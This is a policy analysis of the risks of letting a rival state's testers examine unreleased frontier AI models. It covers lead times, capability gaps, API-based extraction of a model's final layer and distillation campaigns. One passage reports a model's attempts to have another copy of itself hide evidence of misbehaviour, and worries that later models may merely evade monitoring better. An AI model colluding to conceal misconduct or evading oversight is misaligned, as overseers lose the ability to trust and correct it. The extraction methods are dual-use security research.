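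Negotiators sometimes found a way round the problem. For the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, the Americans devised a sensor to place at a Soviet factory. It could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted ones.

This problem is severe when a rival tests an AI model. Coe and Vaynman ask which other secrets are "colocated" with whatever the inspectors need to see. In a test of hacking ability, the tester needs to know how well the model breaks into networks to judge its safety, and a rival would want largely the same information for its own purposes. The missile sensor worked because what inspectors needed to see could be separated from other secrets. That separation is much harder when the rival does the measuring itself.

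In other respects the argument fits badly. The United States and China have not agreed to limit what AI models can do, so a tester would not be checking for cheating. With no agreement to verify, there is no minimum level of monitoring, and the host can offer very little access or none. The argument would apply much more directly if the two governments agreed on such a limit.

Coe and Vaynman also assume that what monitoring exposes cannot help the inspected state, because that state would already have disclosed anything it stood to gain from revealing. This is reasonable for a state that knows its own arsenal, but AI developers do not fully know their own models. A foreign tester might find a dangerous fault that the developer had missed, and the inspected state would then gain from the inspection. The arms control model leaves out the value of such findings, although they are the main reason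 for testing.

The value of early information also depends on how long it would otherwise stay secret. Coe and Vaynman's arms-control model doesn't include a date when an inspected state's secrets would become public anyway, but a developer usually releases its AI model within months of testing. After that, a rival can buy access or, if the model is open-weight, download it. Coe and Vaynman use the term "closed deal" for an agreement that states can verify with their own intelligence. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s are an example, since battleships were large and took years to build. Testing an AI model after its release likewise spares the host from having to admit anyone.

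Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, are pessimistic about arms control for AI. They compared 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armies and the economy use them. States failed to reach arms control agreements on almost every technology that was both hard to distinguish and widely used, such as cyber weapons and modern drones. Vaynman and Volpe expect the same of AI, because inspectors would need to see the inner workings of systems on which many other military and commercial secrets depend. They suggest that states try to regulate behaviour instead of capabilities, though states could then respond only after someone has done harm. However, their forecast is about limits on military AI, and verifying such limits would require much more disclosure than a few days of black-box testing.

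*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper arguing against a race to build superintelligent AI, accepts this pessimism for AI in general but makes an exception for superintelligence projects. These would need the largest data centres, so observers could tell them from ordinary AI work. States could also protect other secrets fairly easily, for example by keeping the computers that train such a system away from those that run military AI. Separating the computers is a plausible safeguard if inspectors only have to count them. It helps less when a rival tests a model like Mythos, which the National Security Agency is reportedly already using against adversaries, because the tester would be examining the same model that the agency uses, even if it ran on separate computers.

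### What allies share with each other

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, considers which information the British and American AI safety institutes should give to their counterparts in other countries. The paper is about a network of cooperating institutes and does not propose sharing with rivals. For any information that would be useful to share, Thurnherr asks whether it is sensitive or proprietary, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or create security risks. If neither is true, the institutes should share it by default. If either is clearly true, they should withhold it from the network, though they might still give it to a particular trusted ally. Less certain cases fall into a "gray area", where the institutes should decide case by case.

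Thurnherr would share some information by default, including testing standards and definitions of an AI incident. Detailed testing methods are in a gray area, as are the results of pre-release tests if the institutes share them after the model's release. Thurnherr reserves pre-release access, and test results shared before release, for trusted allies.

One good reason for an institute to be discreet about test results is that AI companies that give it access voluntarily could withdraw that access if it shared them. Thurnherr accepts that this would matter less if governments could compel companies to share information. But the risk of losing access has little to do with whether a rival would gain anything, since the rival might learn too much even from a foreign test that the company had agreed to.

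Leaks are a more relevant worry. A result is more likely to reach a competitor when more institutes receive it. If a rival's own testers took part, the information would reach the competitor directly, so any sharing that is doubtful among allies is at least as doubtful with a rival. This concern doesn't apply to material that the institutes already publish. Britain's testing software, Inspect, is open to anyone, so p is 1 in the formula and sharing it with a rival gives away nothing.

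Thurnherr also warns that leaked results could point competitors towards research they would not otherwise have thought promising. This is the strongest of the three reasons, and it supports treating results more cautiously before release than after, because a rival can measure many of a model's abilities for itself once the model is on sale. But a rival cannot easily reproduce results from a reduced-safeguard version, because customers never get that version. Those results can stay exclusive long after release, which is a good reason to keep them in the gray area.

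The categories are broad, as Thurnherr acknowledges. Pre-release access and model weights are both in the top tier, though a week of questioning a model remotely reveals far less than a copy of it would. Incident reporting also spans more than one tier, which matters for the planned channel between Washington and Beijing. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) described this channel as a notification system for incidents that threaten national security. Under Thurnherr's framework, it would be easy to agree on what counts as an incident, but it might not be easy to send a detailed report of one, because detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies are in the top tier.

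Even cooperating institutes do much of their joint work on methods. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes an exercise in which institutes and government offices from Britain, Singapore, Japan, Kenya and several other places tested AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, and another covered cybersecurity. The participants focused mainly on how to run and grade such tests, and treated the models' scores as secondary.

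### What rivals could work on together

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Bucknall, Siddiqui, Thurnherr and colleagues (2025), lists four risks of working with a rival on AI safety. Joint work might advance the most capable AI in the world, help the rival more than the host, expose other secrets, or give someone an opportunity to do harm.

Cooperation on evaluations seems unlikely to advance the frontier of AI directly, because a test measures a model without improving it. But a rival that is behind can still benefit a great deal from catching up, even if the best model in the world gets no better.

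The risk of helping the rival more is therefore the important one here, and Bucknall and colleagues give two ways it could happen. Testers use elicitation techniques, methods for getting the best performance out of a model, and some of these also make models more useful. Telling a model to "think step by step" once improved its results on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some of their systems. A developer that wanted a dangerous ability could also use a good test of that ability to measure its progress.

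Both concerns are sound, but they apply more to sharing methods than to giving access. Researchers published "think step by step", so no state had exclusive use of it for long. A technique that works unusually well on one unreleased model might stay secret longer. If the developer runs the model on its own machines during a foreign test, it can also record every prompt the testers send and learn their techniques. A measure of progress can stay useful for years, so a detailed test of weapons knowledge is risky to share even when its scores are old.

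How much a test exposes depends on its subject. Checking whether a model gives false or biased answers requires no state secrets, but a serious test of hacking ability may draw on closely guarded government knowledge. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals should concentrate on less sensitive subjects. This would reduce the risk, but governments would learn little about the dangers that worry them most.

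The testers' government would also have secrets to protect. A set of questions about chemical weapons can reveal what its writers know and which attacks they fear. Chinese officials might hesitate to send their best questions to a model running on an American company's computers, and American officials would have the same doubts about testing a Chinese one.

Testers' opportunity to do harm depends on what they can access. Bucknall and colleagues say that writing a test together carries little risk, but that a joint exercise may give outsiders special access to the testing systems and the models, either of which they could tamper with. The researchers consider evaluations harder to cooperate on than shared safety protocols or methods of verifying claims about AI systems, though they do not advise rivals against cooperating on evaluations.

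## How much lead time does early access buy?

Outside testers have usually had between one and four weeks with an AI model before its public release, so in most cases a rival's testers would have been a few weeks ahead of paying customers. Their lead would have been longer with models that developers held back after testing, as Anthropic did with Mythos. If the tested version was never released, the lead could have lasted until the rival's own laboratories caught up, which takes several months by most estimates.

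### How long testers have had

Developers publish some testing dates in system cards, which describe a new model and its safety tests, and evaluators publish others in their own reports. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the dates for the first five models below. The Mythos 5.1 case comes from ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. SecureBio, one of the testers, examines models for biological risks.

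| Model | Public release | Tester | Testing period | Days from first access to release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | METR | Mostly a single week | Unclear |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | METR | From 10 July | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | From 22 September | 7 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks from 4 November | About 14 |
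| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | 21 |
| Mythos 5.1 | None (partners only, from 1 September 2026) | UK AISI | None before launch | 0 |

These cases all have public dates, so they may not be typical. But the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that compares developers' safety practices, found something similar at one developer. The longest continuous access the company had given any outside tester before a release was more than two weeks and at most three.

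The last column overstates the lead for anything that takes time to measure. METR received its first version of GPT-5 on 10 July but had only preliminary results by 1 August, six days before the release. A tester might notice a striking new ability on the first afternoon but not have a careful estimate of its reliability until barely a week before release, when customers can start making their own estimates.

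Early testers may also examine a model that the developer is still changing. SecureBio tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5, copies that OpenAI had saved at different stages of development. According to *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, UK AISI first tested an early version of Mythos and later found the final version substantially more capable. A rival relying on that first test would have prepared for a weaker model than the final one.

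### From Mythos to Fable 5

Anthropic announced the partners-only Mythos preview on 7 April 2026 and put Fable 5 on general sale on 9 June, 63 days later. This is the best recent test of the argument that models soon become public anyway, because so many people wanted Mythos and could not get it.

Much was public from the start. R&D World noted that Anthropic published a 245-page system card for the preview. By late April, *Claude Mythos Vs. GPT-5.5* had reported that Mythos scored 77.8% on a hard software engineering test, compared with 58.6% for OpenAI's new GPT-5.5. According to pointestimate's *How good is Mythos?*, Mythos was also the first model to complete a simulated attack that UK AISI had built. It finished all 32 steps, which span several connected networks, in at least one of its ten attempts.

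Testers who saw these scores early would therefore have lost most of their lead on 7 April, two months before Fable 5 came out. If they had started testing three weeks before the announcement, they would have been about three weeks ahead.

Customers could also buy something comparable before June. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after the Mythos announcement. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes results for both models with some of their safeguards switched off. GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% of a set of difficult hacking puzzles and Mythos solved 65.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Mythos was clearly better on a second test, scoring 57.2% against 40.7% for GPT-5.5. That test gives the model a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine and scores how powerful an attack it can build.

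A buyer in April could therefore have bought much of what Mythos offered from OpenAI, though with safeguards on. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in China (Gordon, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*). This restriction slows Chinese users but doesn't stop all of them, since the state-sponsored group that Anthropic caught in 2025 was using a commercial model.

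During those 63 days, people outside the chosen group could not question Mythos themselves or use it to test their own software. They had to rely on what Anthropic and UK AISI said it could do. Institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, eventually got access, according to Gordon, and RUSI reports that Anthropic announced a further expansion on 2 June. A Chinese tester with the same access could have spent two months looking for flaws in the systems of Chinese or American banks and power companies. The partners' own discoveries were also private, and they had good reason to keep them private until they had repaired their systems.

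Fable 5 only partly closed the gap, because its stronger safeguards meant that customers got less help with hacking than partners got from Mythos 5. The June directive also interrupted sales after three days, and Fable 5 did not return until 1 July, 85 days after the original announcement. Customers who wanted uninterrupted use of such a model therefore waited closer to three months than two. The version with fewer safeguards had no announced date for general release.

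### When release does not end the lead

Mythos was an extreme case in April, but staged release has since become more common. In June 2026, at the US government's request, OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners, and it told the government who they were. OpenAI called this a temporary step, according to teiss. A tester who sees a model before the partners do gets lead time from both the testing period and the partner stage. The US government's preview can add up to 30 more days.

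On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners. The dates in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) imply that the public got Fable 5.1 the same day, so ordinary users no longer had to wait. But the partners still had a version with relaxed safeguards that nobody else could use. The claim that the model would soon be public was therefore true for most of Fable 5.1's abilities, but not for those that worry governments most.

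Developers never release some systems. Epoch AI's database lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, a research system from May 2026, as unreleased. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever also co-founded, has never released a model. With no release to end it, a rival's lead from testing such a system would last until another company published something similar or the rival's own laboratories built an equivalent.

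Even models that reach the public spend some time inside the company first. Companies need weeks to train a new model to refuse harmful requests, and more time to make it cheap enough to run for millions of people. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* calls the result an "undisclosed-models loophole" and estimates that the best internal models in early 2026 were about two months ahead of anything the public could use.

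The institute thinks American policy does not cover these models. The executive order's preview covers models that a developer plans to release, and it is unclear whether officials can test one still under development. The June controls named Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but not their successors. The institute cites reports that a successor to Mythos finished training late that month, so foreign employees barred from the named models could in principle have used a better one.

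The institute, a Washington think tank, supports the Trump administration's approach and wants the government to see new models sooner, so a large gap helps its case. One of its examples is OpenAI's o3 model, which was announced in December 2024 and released about four months later, in April 2025. The public knew about o3 throughout, so the example is evidence of a long wait for access but little evidence of secrecy. The two-month estimate is still plausible, given how much work comes between training and release.

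This loophole gives the developer a head start over everyone, including outside testers. A tester who gets access a week before release has a week's lead, however long the company's staff have been using the model. If governments adopted the institute's three remedies, two of them would give officials access as soon as a model matched or beat the company's best on the government's classified tests, whatever its stage of development. The third would only have companies report on their internal models, perhaps monthly. If a rival's testers ever received the same early access as officials, their lead would grow from a few weeks to perhaps three months.

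Safety testers have their own reasons to want earlier and deeper access. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and learned from OpenAI about troubling incidents during internal use, including attempts by the model to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR would worry if later models seemed much better behaved, because they might only have become better at evading the monitoring. It thinks a traditional pre-release test cannot determine whether this has happened, which requires deep access to a company's internal systems. Earlier testing with deeper access would also give a rival more time and more to learn.

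### How far the followers trail

Early access to a model is worth less if a rival would soon catch up unaided, even if the model stays secret. Raschka, who writes about how language models work, estimated the gap between closed and open-weight models on 3 December 2026. He used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that scores old and new models on one scale. For each open-weight model, he measured the time between the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score and the day the open-weight model's weights became public.

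By this method, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, because Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score of 337 at the start of September. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release and 177 two days later. Claude Fable 5.2 led all public models with a score of 368.

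A gap measured this way grows by a day every day and drops suddenly when a follower releases a new model, so a single figure depends heavily on the date. Epoch AI therefore averages the gap over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It combines many benchmarks into one score and recalculates the scores many times from random resamples of the results to estimate their uncertainty. An open-weight model counts as having caught up with an older leader if it scores higher than the leader in at least 5% of the resamples. This lenient rule gives an average gap of four months. If the open-weight model's best-estimate score has to be higher than the leader's, the average gap is six months.

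CAISI compares countries instead of open and closed models, and its method resembles the scoring of school exams. It assumes that model *i* has an ability θᵢ and question *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and that the chance of a correct answer is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then looks for the American model whose ability is closest to the Chinese model's. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro this way and found it similar to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish, the gap appeared to be only about two months. DeepSeek's own overall estimate was three to six months, according to Gordon.

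CAISI's higher figure is probably closer to the truth for unfamiliar tasks, even though CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in this race. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some whose questions are not public. Independent work supports this. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and estimated the gap at four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers of open-weight models may tune them more heavily to the public tests, and Epoch AI raises the same possibility about its own estimate.

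The gap in hacking ability seems to be about as long. CAISI judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, to be about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. UK AISI agreed on narrow tasks but found the Chinese model closer to an Anthropic model from November on longer simulated attacks. UK AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier open-weight models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* makes a similar estimate for the later GLM-5.3.

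A few months can make a large difference in practice. In July, the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a British and American study of hacking ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

All these estimates compare models that people outside the company could test. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public models in early December. If the best internal models are two months ahead of the public ones, it was about five months behind those. A tester with access to an internal model could therefore learn about abilities that the rival's own companies would not reach for about five months, or longer if the private benchmarks measure the gap more accurately.

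### What a rival could do with a few weeks

Even a week's lead could be useful to hackers. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in that time but a hospital can't, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. AI has made attackers even faster. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, each needing only one click from the victim. The model worked from security fixes that developers had published but not yet sent to users.

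Repairing a country's networks takes much longer, because thousands of organisations have to install the fixes and some run old equipment they can't easily switch off. A week's notice would let a government do little more than warn its most important operators, and even two months' notice would help much less without access to the model. Chinese officials knew from 7 April that Mythos was good at finding flaws, but they could not use it to find their own. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports UK AISI's warning that defenders are getting less time to prepare as open-weight models catch up; the warning applies equally to hospitals in China and Britain.

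AI companies fall somewhere in between. Their release dates roughly show how quickly they could put a new lesson into a product. Z.ai released four versions of its main model between December 2025 and June 2026, at intervals of 51, 55 and 70 days. Moonshot took 83 days to go from Kimi K2.5 to K2.6. A laboratory could make a small change to a model already in preparation faster than that, but training a much larger one from scratch would take longer. With one to four weeks' notice, it would usually still be working on its response when the American model came out.

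A laboratory that starts three weeks early might finish three weeks early, even if everyone has the news by then. That depends on what it was waiting for. Suppose a Chinese company is 120 days behind, and its government learns three weeks before release that an American model has set a record in software engineering. If the company had been waiting for proof that such a score was possible, it could start at once and cut the gap to about 99 days. But a company already training the best model its chips allow would keep the same schedule and remain 120 days behind.

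Chips seem to be the larger constraint at present. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned in late November that Chinese laboratories could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, the immaturity of Chinese chips and an American crackdown on distillation. Learning a benchmark score early does not help a company buy chips that export controls block, but it might help it raise money. DeepSeek could perhaps have approached outside investors a few weeks sooner if it had known about Mythos earlier, though it would have had to persuade them without being able to show them the evidence.

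The model's outputs could shorten the gap in a way that its scores could not. A joint report by US House committees, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), found that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. The committees were arguing for penalties on such extraction, so they had reason to stress its importance. If they are even partly right, Chinese companies spend some of the gap waiting for American models to be released so they can train on the outputs. For an ordinary release, outputs from a three-week test could bring the Chinese copy forward by at most about three weeks. If the developer withheld the model after the test, the testers' outputs might be the only ones Chinese companies ever got.

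## What could a tester learn about how a model was made that is not already published?

A tester who can only question an unreleased AI model learns very little about how the developer made it, and any customer could learn most of that after release. The developer reveals more if it lets testers read the model's full reasoning, and much more if it shares training documents or has testers work beside its engineers. Chinese developers of open-weight models publish a good deal about their methods, but the leading American companies keep most of their training methods secret, and those methods have become more valuable.

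### What each level of access reveals

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes two ways to benefit from access. "Model theft" means obtaining a working copy by taking the weights or training an imitation on the model's outputs. "Capability reconstruction" means learning enough about the training method and data to build a similar model. The RUSI researchers rated both risks for different kinds of access after workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google supported the project.

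| What the tester can see | Risk of copying the model | Risk of rebuilding it from knowledge of its training |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Medium | Low |
| Weights and other internals | High | Medium |
| Training data and methods | Not rated | High |
| Evaluation data and results | Not rated | Medium |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low |

Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative. They had evaluation companies and independent researchers in mind, so a rival state's testers would presumably pose a greater risk at every level.

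They rate training data and methods as more revealing than the weights for rebuilding a model. This makes sense because the weights are only the end product. Someone who has them can work out the exact architecture, including the number and size of the layers, but can't see which data the developer threw away, how it rewarded good answers or what it tried first. American companies can already inspect DeepSeek's and Moonshot's open-weight models in this way. These gaps would matter less to a rival that obtained a frontier model's weights, since it could run the model. Weights can also leak without spying. In February 2023 Meta gave LLaMA to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

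A tester with black-box access has to guess at the design. Researchers have tried to estimate the undisclosed sizes of some models by comparing their benchmark scores with those of models of known size. Language models also sometimes repeat passages memorised in training, so a tester who asks enough questions can recover fragments of the data. A fragment may show that the developer used a particular website, but it reveals almost nothing about how the developer selected and mixed the rest of the data.

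A tester who can retrain the model learns a little more. They see how it responds to new examples, and might infer something about the developer's fine-tuning methods from how the outputs change. Output probabilities reveal more, and researchers have used them to recover part of a commercial model's design.

### Measuring a hidden layer

In 2024, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that a customer could recover one layer of a commercial model through its public interface. They targeted the last layer, which gives a score to every token that the model could produce next. In symbols,

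z = W g(x)

Here x is the prompt, and g(x) is a list of h numbers that the rest of the model computes from it. The last layer's weights, W, turn those numbers into z, a list with one score for each token in the vocabulary. The number h, called the model's width, gives a rough idea of the model's total size.

A model's vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, while its width, h, is usually a few thousand. Every list of scores is a combination of the same h columns of the final weight matrix, W. If researchers collect the scores for many random prompts, they find that after h prompts each new list is a combination of earlier ones, so the number of independent lists equals the width. In a trial on Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, they counted exactly 2,048 independent lists. The same calculation also recovers W, up to a linear transformation that they cannot determine from the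 scores.

Commercial interfaces did not show customers all the scores, but OpenAI's showed the probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers raise the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers could piece together the full list by pushing a few tokens at a time into the top five. This took millions of queries, but measuring the width of ada, an old OpenAI model, cost only about $1, and recovering its whole last layer cost $4. Recovering the last layer of babbage, which is twice as wide, cost $12.

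Carlini and colleagues also measured the width of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for $200 and $800. They estimated that extracting the whole layer from the version that cost $200 to measure would cost about $2,000, but they did not do it. OpenAI, which had given permission for the experiments, confirmed the measurements and asked the researchers not to publish the GPT-3.5 widths. That same month, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) separately estimated the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo at about 4,096, for less than $1,000.

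After Carlini's team warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in ways that blocked the method or made it more expensive. The method had been about ten times cheaper for customers who could both adjust the scores and see the probabilities, so one remedy the team proposed was to forbid using the two features together.

The researchers didn't need early access for any of this. They used features that OpenAI sold to everyone, so a rival could have done the same on the day of release. The information was also of limited use, since the researchers saw no immediate practical consequences of knowing the last layer and no obvious way to extend the method to earlier layers.

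Early testers could have one advantage, because a developer may show them the probability of every token to help them find rare dangerous answers. They could then work out the model's width with a few thousand queries, whereas a customer using the old interface needed millions. This would save a rival a few hundred dollars and a few weeks' wait, which is hardly a strategic advantage.

### Evaluations and distillation campaigns

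A rival can imitate a model's behaviour without knowing how the developer produced it. *JudgeStealer* (2026), a paper on copying models that grade other models' work, treats this as a separate kind of extraction from recovering a model's components. Hiding the model's output probabilities does not prevent imitation, because a rival can train an imitation on the model's text alone. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and Xu, 2026) compares six text-only imitation attacks and ten defences. Some of the simulated attackers paraphrase the text or translate it back and forth before training on it, which may remove traces of where it came from.

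Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on real distillation campaigns. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The table compares those campaigns with two hypothetical evaluations. The first is a test as long as DualChem, with ten attempts at each question. In the second, an AI agent makes ten attempts at each of 100 tasks and takes 100 steps per attempt.

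| Activity | Exchanges with the model |
|---|---|
| MiniMax's campaign | Over 13 million |
| Moonshot's campaign | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek's campaign | Over 150,000 |
| Imaginary test with 600 questions | 6,000 |
| Imaginary test with 100 agent tasks | 100,000 |

MiniMax's campaign was more than 2,000 times as large as the question test. But the model responds at every step of an agent test, so two agent tests of this size would produce more exchanges than DeepSeek's whole campaign. Evaluations can therefore be large enough to be useful for distillation.

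The content of the exchanges matters at least as much as their number. Testers ask the same questions many times, whereas a company collecting training material wants variety. But a full record of an agent completing a hard programming task is good training material, and Moonshot and MiniMax both concentrated on coding and tool use. DeepSeek got more out of fewer exchanges by choosing them carefully. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. They also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, and DeepSeek could use the grades to train its own model.

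Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning too. A tester allowed to read a model's full reasoning would not have to reconstruct it. That access is probably the most valuable thing a purely remote test could give a rival's AI companies.

The host would struggle to distinguish an honest evaluation from a distillation campaign by looking at the traffic. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) starts from the observation that each query in such a campaign looks plausible by itself, so suspicion builds up only over many queries. Anthropic looks for signs such as huge numbers of repetitive requests that target one narrow ability, but a thorough test of a model's hacking skills would look much the same.

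Anthropic has an interest in how people read these figures, because it supports export controls on chips and argues that the campaigns show why the controls are needed. But Just Security reports that OpenAI also complained, telling a House committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions and systematically harvested its models' outputs.

### What a test would add to a customer's access

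Chinese companies have had little trouble becoming customers despite Anthropic's ban, because resellers offer access through large networks of fake accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, and when Anthropic closes an account, a new one replaces it. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

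For an ordinary release, then, a rival that tested the model first would gain a few weeks and an account that nobody was trying to close. It could study the model's abilities just as well after the release. For example, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used public models to assess for METR how well AI can help with AI research, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

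Testers can get a version of the model with reduced safeguards, which customers never get. This version might produce complete examples of successful attacks. A company in the rival state could train its own model on these examples, and on any hidden reasoning that the developer let the testers read.

Testers may also see a model at more than one stage of training, as SecureBio did with GPT-5.5, while customers see only the final version. Testers could compare the stages to learn which abilities improved late in training, and so what the developer had been working on. For example, they could learn that the developer had found a way to improve the model's chemistry skills, but not what the method was.

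### What the field publishes

Much of the knowledge used in testing is already public. Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot (unrelated to the Chinese company) are testing tools that anyone can use. Developers publish benchmark scores and long system cards. Many also publish safety frameworks, which set out what they will do if a model becomes dangerous, and a Chinese government think tank has released safety commitments signed by leading Chinese developers. A rival would gain almost nothing by learning these things from a test.

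AI researchers have also long published their work across borders. American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's research lab in China published deep residual networks, a way of connecting layers that makes very deep networks easier to train. American companies' language models rely on such connections today.

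Some developers still describe their training in detail, so outsiders can learn a lot about their models without testing them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations from Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computing each took to develop. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

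The companies with the strongest models publish less about how they make them. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of large models. Google withheld similar details about PaLM 2. An unreleased model from either company could therefore have been made with methods that a rival could not learn from published papers.

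Even so, both OpenAI and Anthropic have recently published figures that they used to guard closely. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released measurements of the company's pretraining loss on 22 November. Loss measures how badly a model predicts a text that it has not seen. For a text of N tokens,

L = −(1/N) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_N | x₁, …, x_N₋₁)]

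Loss is lower when a model gives more probability to the tokens that actually come next. Pachocki wants developers to use it as a shared measure for deciding when to slow down. He acknowledged that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the need for common safety measures outweighed this. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, praised the disclosure as great and rare transparency.

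Analysts could learn something from OpenAI's published loss curve within two days. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times faster. A rival can now see that OpenAI improved its pretraining sharply around February, but the curve does not show how, and OpenAI has not published the method.

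Anthropic followed on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which gave the loss of its models since 2023, including three it had not released. A detailed account in Chinese, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), was online by 6:35 the next morning in Beijing. It gave a loss of 0.225 for the November internal model and 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the strongest model on sale. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, the internal model scored 186.3 and Fable 5.2 scored 179.4. Chinese readers therefore knew how good Anthropic's best unreleased model was without anyone in China having tested it.

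A tester who could see a model's output probabilities could calculate its loss on any text, but could not easily have reproduced Kaplan's and Pachocki's curves. Those curves describe models straight after pretraining, and testers usually get a model after later training has changed its probabilities.

### Why withheld methods have become more valuable

Developers can improve their models by using more computing power or by using it more efficiently, which is called algorithmic progress. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities over the past few years. He revealed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many with considerably fewer, whereas outsiders had usually guessed higher.

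If so, a rival without enough chips has more to gain from a secret method than people used to think. Suppose an American company trains a model with 10²⁶ operations, using a new method that makes each operation three times as productive. A Chinese company without the method uses 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The American company then has ten times as much effective computing. If the Chinese company learns the method, that ratio falls to about 3.3 without the company buying any more chips.

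Some proposals for international agreements have assumed that sharing methods would be safe if governments monitored all the large computing centres. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic's figures undermine this plan because smaller centres might be enough to use the published methods. Another user replied that Kaplan's figures cover "most" of the models and that Mythos and Fable may well have needed more computing power. The reply is fair, and Anthropic has not said which models the figures cover.

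The value of a method also depends on who uses it, since many methods work better in larger training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports that the Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, made training about 6 times as efficient as an older design in runs of roughly 10¹⁵ operations and 28 times as efficient at 10¹⁷. Researchers extrapolate a gain of about 91 times at the scale for which its inventors introduced it in 2017. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes the same pattern in more recent innovations. A Chinese company with fewer chips might therefore get less than the threefold gain in the example above.

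Kaplan still considers computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. A list of failed experiments is therefore valuable too, especially to a company with few chips. Developers almost never publish such lists, and a tester could not get one by questioning the finished model.

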